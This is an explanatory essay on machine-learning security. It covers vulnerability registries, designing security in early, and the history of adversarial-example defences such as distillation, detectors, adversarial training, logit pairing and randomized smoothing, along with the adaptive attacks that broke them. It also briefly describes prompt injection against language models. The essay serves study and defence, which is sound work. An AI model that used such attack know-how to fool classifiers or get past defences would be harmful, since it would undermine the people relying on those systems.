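The code that connects models can fail too. In the products Evtimov and colleagues tested, the weaknesses often came from how ordinary program logic combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next had to process data its developers had never planned for. Making each model more accurate did not solve this.

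### Vulnerability registries

Security teams track software flaws by number, using a system called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The two PHP2Shell flaws, for example, are CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. Spring and colleagues report that the system began in 1999 and had about 140,000 entries by August 2020. The US National Vulnerability Database accepts only flaws that have a CVE number, so government rules requiring agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities apply, in effect, only to numbered ones.

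The CVE system, which assigns numbers to publicly known software vulnerabilities, works well for bugs in machine learning software. A memory error in TensorFlow received the number CVE-2018-10055, just as an error in a web browser would. Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in learning algorithms and trained models also received numbers.

A security flaw can lie in a particular program, or in a protocol or an algorithm. An SQL injection flaw in an email service is in one program, and its owner can fix it. Email's unverified "From" line is a flaw in a protocol, and every program that follows the protocol inherits it. Adversarial examples look more like a flaw in an algorithm, a category that had mostly concerned cryptography. The best precedent was MD5, an algorithm for computing hashes. Researchers showed that an attacker could create two different files with the same MD5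 hash, a weakness recorded as CVE-2004-2761. Software developers could respond by switching to a stronger hash algorithm.

No similar replacement was available for neural networks. In March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a note on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual training method. CERT/CC called the problem "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and said it could be used to force arbitrary misclassifications. Finding a successful input took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers.

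CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended training models on adversarial examples, which makes attacks harder but does not guarantee that they fail, and surrounding the model with other protections. The note listed no vendors because it did not describe a flaw in any particular product. It had an internal number, VU#425163, but no CVE number. Its severity score was 0, with every field of the assessment empty, whereas the PHP2Shell flaws scored 9.2 out of 10. The scoring method requires a specific product and a specific consequence, which a general warning about classifiers lacks, so the zero did not mean that the problem was harmless. CERT/CC warned in the same note that attackers could make a car change lanes.

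The note also describes an altered input that differs from the original by less than "some arbitrary" amount and receives any label the attacker wants. If this means any amount, however small, the claim is too strong, because a small enough change cannot alter the label when a network clearly prefers one label and its scores change smoothly with the input. Gradient descent is not the only cause either, since decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which normally don't use it, were also easy to fool in Papernot's experiments.

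Spring and colleagues, some of whom had helped to write the note, concluded that the CVE rules could cover machine learning without being rewritten. Under those rules, the organisations that assign numbers may decide what counts as a vulnerability, but they must accept any issue that a product's owner regards as one. Deciding how many numbers to assign is harder, because a flaw gets its own number only if it can be fixed independently of others, and nobody knew how to fix adversarial examples at all. Spring and colleagues proposed giving each distinct learning algorithm its own number, just as two browsers get separate numbers for the same type of memory error.

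A trained model fits the system better because it is a product with an owner. The owner can retrain it, but the new version may not be safe, because the old adversarial examples, or slightly modified ones, may still work.

CWE, a list of general types of weakness, had one entry for adversarial attacks by 2020. That entry, CWE-1039, covers recognition systems that fail to handle deliberately altered inputs. Researchers in a project led by Microsoft and Harvard had listed 11 deliberate failure modes, including poisoning and model theft. Spring and colleagues compared CWE's entry with that list and estimated that CWE needed at least ten more.

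Flaws in products built on language models have since received CVE numbers. One example is CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak a user's data. In these cases, the registry could list a vendor, who could change the software around the model.

Dempsey (2021) argued in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* that the practices for disclosing and managing software flaws could also help with attacks on AI. Evtimov and colleagues proposed a public database modelled on CVE. An entry might be a video in which a detector overlooks an important object, with the correct labels attached, so that other developers could add it to their training data. They would still have to find out whether retraining had worked, whereas a site owner can learn from a CVE entry which version to install.

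Engineers might also have to wait before using the retrained model. In the products that Evtimov and colleagues studied, other programs relied on a model's outputs following a familiar pattern, so engineers had to run the old and new versions side by side until the new one had processed enough data. A model with known weaknesses could therefore stay in use for a long time. Evtimov and colleagues suggested leaving the model unchanged and placing separate defences around it, which engineers could update as soon as they learned of a new attack.

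## The argument for building security in from the start

Goodfellow hoped machine learning could avoid a situation in which engineers keep a weak model in service because other programs depend on it. In the interview that insideHPC published, he said it was "very hard to build a working system first and then add security later". He hoped that early research on attacks would let developers make learning algorithms secure from the start instead of patching them years later.

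Goodfellow did not explain why adding security later is hard, but the usual explanation is that people come to rely on what the insecure design allows. Email is an example. In the early 1980s, the designers of the mail protocol expected cooperating institutions to run the mail servers, so they let senders write any address in the "From" line. Mailing lists then passed on messages under the author's address, and news websites let readers send an article to a friend from the reader's own address. Once forgery became common, a check strict enough to stop it would also stop these legitimate uses. In April 2014, Yahoo asked other mail services to reject messages with a Yahoo address in the "From" line unless they passed such a check. Messages that Yahoo users sent to mailing lists began to bounce, and list operators had to change how their software worked.

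If the protocol had verified senders from the start, programmers would have written mailing-list software to suit it. The argument is therefore that designers should think about attackers before anyone else depends on the design. It assumes that changes are harder to make later, and that designers can tell early what protection they will need.

### SQL injection and memory errors

Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but the attacks did not peak until around 2010. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that SQL databases had by then become a core part of many websites, few of which were protected. After a decade of break-ins and data leaks, programmers adopted better methods and safer defaults, and SQL injection is now rare on websites.

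The repair was fairly easy, because a programmer could switch one website to parameterised queries without asking anyone else to change anything. Most of the harm from the delay came from the data that attackers stole in the meantime. Some vulnerable code also remained in use, and in 2023 criminals used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations.

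Memory errors are an older problem. C and C++ let a program write to memory without checking that the location belongs to the data it is handling. If a program reserves space for 100 characters and copies in 150, the extra 50 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who chooses those 50 characters can sometimes take control of the program. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors by checking the code before it runs and checking each access while it runs.

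Google built much of the Android operating system in C and C++, and began adding Rust more than ten years after the first Android phones went on sale. It left most of the old code in place and wrote more and more of the new code in Rust. Memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that their share of Android's vulnerabilities fell from more than 70% in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025.

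Google's older C and C++ code had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. The Android team had found one in roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. A single flaw is weak evidence of the true rate, but even at the top of the 95% confidence interval, about 5.6 flaws, the density would be 1.1 per million lines, some 900 times lower than in C and C++. The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage a little, because people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code.

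The team caught that one flaw before release. Attackers could not have exploited it anyway, because Android's memory allocator places protected gaps around some blocks of memory. A program that writes past the end of such a block crashes instead of corrupting other data.

Android therefore added security late with great success, and without slowing its engineers down. They spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and they rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

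### Names and routes on the internet

Adding authentication to the internet's basic protocols has taken much longer. The domain name system, designed in 1983, translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A server looking up a name accepted any reply that matched the question and carried the right identification number, which had only 65,536 possible values.

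In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky showed that an attacker could make a server send repeated queries about a domain and flood it with forged replies until one matched a query's ID number. That July, software vendors released a coordinated fix that made servers send each query from a randomly chosen port. A forged reply then had to match the port as well, which raised the number of combinations to as many as four billion. The fix made forgery much harder without changing the protocol, but it did not prove that a reply was genuine.

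Digital signatures can prove that a domain record is authentic. Engineers published the first standard for signing domain records in 1997, found that it would not work well on a large scale, and had largely redesigned it by 2005. The operators of the root, the top level of the domain name system, began signing their records in 2010. But signatures protect users only if the domain's owner signs its records and the server looking up the name checks the signatures. Neither has much reason to act until the other does, and most domains are still unsigned.

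Internet routing has a similar history. Under the Border Gateway Protocol, which dates from 1989, each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to some of YouTube's addresses. The false route spread abroad and made YouTube unreachable for much of the world for about two hours.

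Since 2011, owners of internet addresses have been able to publish signed records of which network may announce them. By 2024, these records covered more than half of the routes for the older and more widely used type of address. But the records identify only the network at the end of a route, so an attacker can still invent a path that leads to the right network.

These cases support the claim that a widely shared design is hard to change. It is less clear that the original designers could have done better. Public-key signatures were slow on the computers of 1983, and a protocol that required them might never have become popular. When engineers later designed signatures for domain names, they had 14 years of experience and still had to start again.

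### Replacing the mathematics

Signatures depend on cryptography, which can itself need replacing. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting code will not remove them. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies had issued a joint statement that also found no "immediate and widespread threat".

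The US standards institute NIST had already published its first post-quantum standards in 2024 to replace older public-key algorithms that a large quantum computer could break. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the new standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The discovery therefore sped up a change already under way because of the quantum threat. The two companies had expected to take several more years to move their own systems, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they and six other large technology companies backed the US government's call for everyone to move faster.

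Past changes of this kind have been slow. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes an NSA estimate that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, explains that an organisation making the change has to find out where it uses public-key algorithms, update the systems that issue and check its keys, and decide what to do about equipment it cannot update.

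Organisations can make the problem worse by continuing to buy equipment without the new protection. The NSA warns that they may later have to replace the hardware at great cost (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Some of it may be impossible to secure at all (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). For systems that cannot change yet, the NSA suggests, as a stopgap, larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with a 3,072-bit key.

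Even a successful upgrade cannot undo all the harm from a delay. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt once they can. An organisation that changes its encryption algorithm in 2030 does not protect messages that adversaries recorded in 2026.

The designers of older systems could not have known which cryptographic algorithms would fail, but they could have made them easy to replace. Security engineers call this crypto-agility. Web encryption has some of it, because a browser and a website agree on an algorithm at the start of each connection. Both can add a new algorithm and keep the old one until everyone has switched. A device with its algorithm fixed in hardware can't switch this way.

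The new standards may not last forever either. A few days before the joint announcement, Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind two of them. It did not lead to a practical attack, but Otto reports that it left the company "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run.

### Does a late repair always cost more?

Advocates of early security often say that delay makes problems many times more expensive to fix. In a widely cited list from 2001, the software engineers Barry Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is often 100 times as expensive as fixing it during early design, though the ratio was closer to five for small, non-critical systems.

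Later evidence casts doubt on any general multiple for how much more effort a late fix takes. Tim Menzies and colleagues examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that problems did not consistently take much more effort to resolve in later phases. However, their data came from defects that teams fixed during development, not from flaws in a protocol that thousands of organisations had already adopted.

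Comparing Android with the domain name system suggests that the number of people who have to act together matters more than the age of the system. Google could start writing Rust when it chose and run the new code alongside the old, whereas no single organisation could make signed domain names work. If so, designers should worry most about the parts of a system that outsiders will build on, because they can change the other parts later with reasonable effort.

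### Design principles for learning systems

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight principles for designing secure computer systems. They added two from physical security, work factor and compromise recording, which they thought suited computers less well. Papernot (2018) applied all ten to machine learning systems in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*.

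| Principle | Meaning | Example for a learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep protections small and simple | Train carefully on adversarial examples instead of using a more elaborate defence |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless there is a reason to allow it | Withhold the answer when the model's confidence is low |
| Complete mediation | Check every access | Control who can query the model, and verify its data |
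| Open design | Do not depend on keeping the design secret | Expect attackers to copy the model through its answers |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys instead of one | Combine models trained on independently collected data |
| Least privilege | Give each program only the access it needs | Remove the system's access to its training data after training |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little as possible between users | Send untrusted queries to a slower but more robust model |
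| Psychological acceptability | Make protections easy to use correctly | Show which training examples support an answer |
| Work factor | Compare the cost of an attack with the attacker's resources | Do not rely on a CAPTCHA that stops software if people will solve it cheaply |
| Compromise recording | Keep reliable records of successful attacks | Log queries that closely match training records |

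Some security principles carry over easily to machine learning. Removing access to the training data, for instance, is an ordinary administrative decision. Fail-safe defaults are harder to apply because the system needs a reliable sign that something is wrong. Low confidence is a poor sign, since the model gave the altered panda image the wrong label with 99% confidence. Papernot acknowledged that an attacker can adapt to a confidence threshold, and argued only that the threshold makes the attack require more effort.

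He also proposed a fail-safe default for models that keep learning after deployment. The system trains a candidate model on each new batch of data and tests it on held-out examples. If the candidate performs too differently from the current model, the system discards the candidate and the batch. An attacker trying to shift an intrusion detector's boundary would then have to do it gradually. The test would probably miss a backdoor, though, because the held-out examples do not contain the attacker's trigger.

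The larger difficulty is that there is no precise rule for correct behaviour. Papernot could say only informally that a model should perform its task correctly on every valid input and do nothing else.

Privacy is an exception. A training algorithm M is differentially private if, for any two training sets d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(d′) ∈ S]

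Here ε limits the loss of privacy and is unrelated to the ε that limits pixel changes in attacks on images. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding one patient's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. An attacker who sees the trained model therefore learns little about whether that patient was in the data. The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows and whatever attack they use, including attacks not yet invented.

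Developers can design a training method to meet this definition. PATE, which Papernot helped to create, divides the records among many models and lets them vote on the label for each new example. Each record can influence only one model, and so only one vote. PATE also adds random noise to the vote count to hide that vote. When Papernot's group released a label only if the models strongly agreed, the labels became more accurate and less privacy was lost. Developers could build in this protection from the start because researchers had already defined exactly what it had to guarantee.

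### Anticipating the attacker

Designers can look for attacks themselves even without a precise definition of security. Biggio and Roli contrast a reactive cycle with a proactive one. In the reactive cycle, an attacker studies the system and attacks it, and the designer then studies the attack and responds. In the proactive cycle, the designer takes both roles before releasing the system, identifying likely threats, simulating the attacks, adding countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeating the process.

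For example, a company could run the good-word attack on its own spam filter and spread the filter's weights more evenly before releasing it. But the company would be prepared only for attacks its staff had imagined, which in 2004 might not have included image spam.

*Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), by McGraw, Bonett and colleagues, proposed a more systematic approach that starts with a system's design. Gary McGraw had written an early book on software security, and his group thought Papernot's work was mostly about protecting a system that already existed. Their method, architectural risk analysis, came from software engineering. Engineers divide a system into parts, ask what each part assumes about the others and how an attacker could exploit those assumptions, rank the risks, and look for ways to control them.

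In an interview with The Parallax (*Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security (Q&A)*), Gary McGraw applied the argument for building security in from the start to a typical learning system. An attacker might interfere with the raw data from a sensor, the program that prepares the data, or the step where developers split the data into training and validation sets. The training algorithm, the evaluation and the finished product also carry risks. An engineer who looked only at the finished model would miss most of these risks.

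McGraw and colleagues also suggested changing what the model receives. Just as human hearing covers only a limited range of frequencies, a designer could remove image details that are unnecessary for the task. A model cannot respond to a faint pattern it never receives. This might help against changes as small as those to the panda, but the stickers on the stop sign are large enough to survive any filter that leaves the sign readable.

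McGraw told The Parallax that the carelessness of machine learning developers reminded him of software in the early 1990s. He said the research on attacks had not settled how to fix these systems, "or if they're even fixable".

### What if nobody knows the protection?

The main objection to Goodfellow's argument is that developers cannot build in a protection that nobody knows how to make. The successful late repairs to software all used known methods. Programmers had parameterised queries long before most websites adopted them, and memory-safe languages are older than Android. Nobody had an equivalent for adversarial examples in 2017, and no defence proposed since has solved the problem in general.

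David C raises the same objection about language models, which process instructions and data as one stream of text and predict what comes next. He therefore thinks there is a good chance that developers will never be able to prevent prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it reads, as fully as they can prevent SQL injection.

Early research could still have been worthwhile as a search for a defense. The post-quantum standards were ready in 2026 because cryptographers had started work on them many years before anyone urgently needed them. That search succeeded, but an early start on adversarial examples did not guarantee a defense before companies began selling the models.

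One reply to the objection is that a designer who cannot stop a model from being fooled can still limit the harm that follows. The owner of a building might require a key card as well as a matching face, so that an intruder whose printed glasses fool the face recognition would also have to steal a card. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, and it does not require better face recognition.

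David C gives similar advice for language models. Ordinary code, which follows fixed rules, should restrict the actions that a model can trigger. A model that reads email from strangers should have access only to tools that its owner would let those strangers use. If the remaining risk is too great, he suggests not using a language model for the task.

Limiting what a model can do helps less when the model's judgement is the protection. If a malware detector passes a malicious program as harmless, restricting the detector's permissions will not stop the program from doing damage. The computer has to restrict the program instead, for example by running unfamiliar software without access to personal files. This can prevent some damage, but it makes legitimate new software less useful.

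The timing argument applies to these limits even though nobody has solved the underlying problem. A company can easily launch an assistant that has no access to its customers' bank accounts. But if it grants that access and customers come to rely on the assistant to pay their bills, removing the access later will break something they use, just as stricter checks on the "From" line broke mailing lists.

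## Defences proposed, broken and proved, 2014 to 2026

A website that used a CAPTCHA to block spammers' programs had to choose first how to distort the text. A spammer could then collect examples, label them and train a network to read them. Goodfellow notes that software has been breaking these tests since 2013. The website was the attacker in this case, because it was trying to fool a model, and it lost because the spammer could train the model after seeing the distorted text.

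With adversarial examples, the defender usually has to move first. A small game shows how much this matters. Suppose a defender can choose protection A or B, and an attacker can choose attack a or b. Protection A stops only attack a, and B stops only b. If the attacker has to choose first, the defender picks the matching protection and always wins. If the defender has to choose first, the attacker always wins, with the same options as before. In general, if L is the defender's loss, θ the defender's choice and δ the attacker's, then

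max_δ min_θ L(θ, δ) ≤ min_θ max_δ L(θ, δ)

The left side is the loss when the attacker commits first, and the right side is the loss when the defender does.

Researchers who propose a defence often test it on existing attacks, which they can design it to resist. Once they publish, others can design an adaptive attack, meaning one made for that defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker also needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does.

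In 2014, Goodfellow's group developed one of the first defences for neural networks. They trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method, which cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Attacks that used more computation still broke the defence.

### Defensive distillation

A more promising defence followed a year later. A classifier first computes a score z for each label and then converts the scores into probabilities:

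pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

The number T, called the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together. If two labels have scores of 5 and 0, their probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7% at a temperature of 1, but 51% and 49% at a temperature of 100.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, trained one network at a high temperature and recorded the probabilities it gave to each training image. They then trained a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities, and ran it at a temperature of 1. The probabilities contain more information than plain labels, for instance that a certain 7 looks a little like a 1, and they hoped this would make the second network less sensitive to small changes in an image. On one network, the defence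 reduced the success rate of the attack they tested from 95% to less than 0.5%.

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a slightly modified standard attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they presented three stronger attacks that succeeded every time.

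The second paper also explains why the earlier attacks had failed. To give confident answers at a temperature of 100, the distilled network had to learn scores about 100 times larger than usual. When it ran at a temperature of 1, its probabilities became extreme. If the correct label's score is 500 points ahead of another label's, the other label's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. That is too small for an ordinary 32-bit number, so the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so it gives the attack no direction in which to change the input.

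But multiplying every score by 100 does not change which score is highest, so the network can still make the same mistakes. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this by varying the temperature. Raising it from 1 to 100 had cut the older attack's success from 91% to 0.5%, but the temperature had almost no effect on how much their own attack had to change an image (correlation −0.05). They could also fool the distilled network without using its gradient, by designing examples on an ordinary network and making them strong enough to transfer.

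Researchers call this effect gradient masking. An attacker who follows the gradient of the model's loss looks for small changes to an image that increase the loss, until the model gets the image wrong. Gradient masking flattens the loss around the original image, so the gradient gives the attacker little guidance, but it doesn't remove the images that the model gets wrong. An attacker can still find them by using the gradients of a similar substitute model.

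### Ten detectors

Some researchers built systems that only had to detect adversarial examples and refuse to answer, which looked easier than classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers.

One detector added an eleventh label, "adversarial", to a classifier of the ten digits. It caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know it was there. An attacker who did know could treat the eleventh label as one more answer to avoid, and then succeeded every time with changes to the image that had to be only about 10% larger. On colour photographs, even when the attacker was unaware of it, the detector could catch 70% of attacks only by also rejecting 40% of ordinary pictures.

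The most resistant detector ran each image through the network many times, switching off random parts each time, and flagged the image if the answers disagreed too much. It still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They worked out why the search was getting stuck, redesigned it to fool many random versions of the network at once, and then succeeded 98% of the time. A tester who stopped after the first attack would have concluded that the defence worked. The defence did force the attacker to make changes about 80% larger on digits, where they were close to noticeable, and five times larger on colour photographs, where they were still invisible.

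Against an attacker who knew about them, five of the ten detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Many of the detectors were responding to traces of particular attack algorithms. Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody had yet found a property that separates adversarial examples in general from ordinary images.

### Hidden gradients

By 2018, most researchers who proposed a defence knew they should test it against strong attacks that follow the gradient in many small steps. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. All nine papers reported resistance to white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven of the defences turned out to rely on gradient masking.

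The seven defences masked the gradient in different ways. Some processed the image in abrupt steps, so the gradient was zero between steps. Others made random changes to the image or the network, so the gradient changed each time it was computed. A few passed the image through such a long series of calculations that the gradient became too small or too large to be useful. Athalye and colleagues found a way to estimate a usable direction for the attack in each case. Without the adversarial training that some of the papers had added, six of the defences fell to an accuracy of between 0% and 9%. The seventh, which protected a digit classifier, kept 55%.

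They also listed warning signs that a defender can check for before publishing, though these do not catch every case. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one. If it does worse, it is failing for some reason other than the model's robustness. An attack should succeed more often when the attacker may make larger changes, and every time when there is no limit. A random search should not find mistakes that a gradient search misses.

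The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy on small colour photographs, close to what its designers had reported.

### Adversarial training as a game

That defence came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They began by writing down what a defender who has to move first should want:

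min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image, y its correct label, and S the set of changes the attacker may make, for example shifting each pixel's brightness by up to 8 levels out of 255. The inner part finds the change δ that raises the loss L most. The outer part finds the parameters θ that minimise the average (E) of this worst loss. If the result were close to zero, hardly any permitted change to a typical image would fool the model.

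Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it. For each batch of images, it does the following:

1. Start from a random point within the permitted changes to each image.
2. Take several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, returning to the limit whenever a step goes past it.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping their correct labels.
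4. Repeat with the next batch, computing new attacks against the updated parameters.

The attacks in step 2 always respond to the current model, so the training prepares it for an attacker who acts after the defender has chosen a model. The 2014 method also generated new attacks as the model changed, but it computed each one in a single step. Mądry and colleagues found that when the permitted changes were large, a network trained that way learned to recognise only the narrow set of examples that one step produces and did not resist stronger attacks.

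They also needed evidence that their search was finding nearly the worst changes. For several images, they started it from 100,000 random points. The searches ended in many places, but with very similar losses. From this, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, though a rare and much worse change could still exist.

| | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
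| Largest change per pixel (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary training, unaltered images | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Adversarial training, unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial training, strongest attack tested | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about eight percentage points. This loss would be expected if Ilyas's group was right that ordinary networks rely partly on patterns that are useful but easy to reverse, because a network that stops using those patterns has less information with which to classify images. Adversarial training also needs larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on strong attacks, some small ones that had learned digits well with ordinary training gave every image the same label.

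The protection applies mainly to the kind of change used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit classifier against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and found that its accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker could go slightly beyond that limit. Goodfellow reports that attackers also broke it by limiting the total change across all pixels instead of the change to each one. Turning ten pixels from black to white is a total change of only 10, compared with 235 for changing all 784 pixels by 0.3, but the classifier hadn't trained on such changes because each of the ten pixels changes by more than 0.3. Stickers on a stop sign similarly make a large change to a small area.

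### Logit pairing and the price of a defence

Training a network against attacks of k steps each takes roughly k times as long as ordinary training. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, were the first to apply Mądry's method to the larger photographs of ImageNet, using 53 machines for about six days. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels, the resulting network classified only 3.9% of attacked photographs correctly, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network.

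They then added a second goal to the training, called logit pairing. Ordinary adversarial training trains the network to give a photograph and its altered version the same label. Logit pairing also trains it to give both images similar scores for all the other labels (logits are the scores before conversion to probabilities). Accuracy on attacked photographs rose to 27.9%. Goodfellow called this the state of the art in his keynote of May 2018.

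The keynote also asked when such a defence would be worth using. Logit pairing lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs to 72%, so a system that was seldom attacked would make more mistakes with it than without it. If a fraction p of the inputs are attacks, a defence pays off when

p × (accuracy gained on attacks) > (1 − p) × (accuracy lost on ordinary inputs)

Goodfellow calculated that logit pairing was worth using only if at least about 7.1% of inputs came from attackers. That threshold corresponds to a gain of 27.2 points on attacked photographs and a loss of about two points on ordinary ones. The calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful and that attackers don't prefer weaker models. A bank might accept a larger drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs to stop one expensive fraud, but an app that sorts holiday photographs would probably never see 7.1% of its inputs come from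 attackers. Mądry's method without logit pairing was not the best choice at any rate of attack, because the undefended network did better when attacks were rare and logit pairing did better when they were common.

Goodfellow warned that the accuracies under attack were only upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. Two months after the keynote, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) described such an attack. It ran for up to 1,000 steps, while the attacks in the original tests had used at most ten. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time.

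Logit pairing had made the loss function bumpier around each image, so an attack needed more steps to make the same progress. When an attack could change each pixel by up to the full 16 levels, accuracy was roughly 0% both for an undefended network and for one with logit pairing. Because logit pairing gave no gain under attack and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, it isn't worth using, whatever share of inputs are attacks.

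Engstrom and colleagues tested the networks that Kannan's group had released. Kannan's group accepted the result but said that the 27.9% came from networks it had not released. The group had also written in its paper that the method was not yet sufficient to secure a real system and that attacks on it might follow.

Goodfellow had hoped that a simple change to how networks learn would solve the problem for all attacks, including those nobody knew how to measure. By 2018 he was calling the outcome disappointing. The best results came from training directly on the kind of input change that the test measured, and they did not extend to other kinds of changes to the input.

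### Thirteen more defences

The criticism changed how researchers tested their defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that hardly any defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences from the three main machine learning conferences to see whether better testing had led to better defences.

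The attacks got past all thirteen defences, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a model without the defence. They needed no new techniques and were simpler than the attacks in the original papers. Many of those papers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others used an attack that maximised a quantity that did not correspond well to fooling the model, so even a perfect search would have failed.

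One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested deliberately masked its gradients, two years after the warning about masked gradients. It kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, so small changes to the input made the output jump unpredictably. Several other papers combined a new idea with adversarial training and reported that the combination worked better than either alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training by itself, because the attack used in training was too weak.

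No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, and that a person has to study each defence and look for its weak point. They added that some of the underlying ideas might still have value. Twelve of the thirteen groups confirmed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

### Testing and proof

Testing a model against an attack can reveal failures but can't rule out others. If an attack fools a model on 54 of 100 images, the model is vulnerable on at least those 54, but a better attack might fool it on 60. Mądry's photograph classifier was right 50.0% of the time against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step one. For the digit classifier, more steps and more starting points lowered the figure from 93.2% to 89.3%.

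Some reported accuracies are too high to be valid measures of robustness. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change pixels by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same plain grey, and then no classifier can do better than guess. The paper reported 70% because the attack used in its test was weak.

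Security requires an upper limit on failures, which only a proof can establish. The proof is easy for a linear classifier with two labels, weights w and constant b. The distance from an image x to the boundary between the labels is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, and no shorter change can alter the answer. A neural network's boundary is far more complicated. As of 2019, programs that could determine exactly whether a harmful change exists worked only on networks of up to moderate size. Faster programs used approximations and often could not certify an image even when it was safe.

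### A proof from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided having to analyse the network. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the winning label to a fraction p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, then no change to the image shorter than

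R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the combined answer. The length of a change is again the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The function Φ⁻¹ gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a fraction p of the values fall. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of values are below 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud of points centred on the image. The network labels 90% of the cloud "stop". An attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud by the same amount, and some of it may move into a region where the network gives another label. The shape of that region is unknown, so the proof has to assume the worst shape consistent with the 90% figure.

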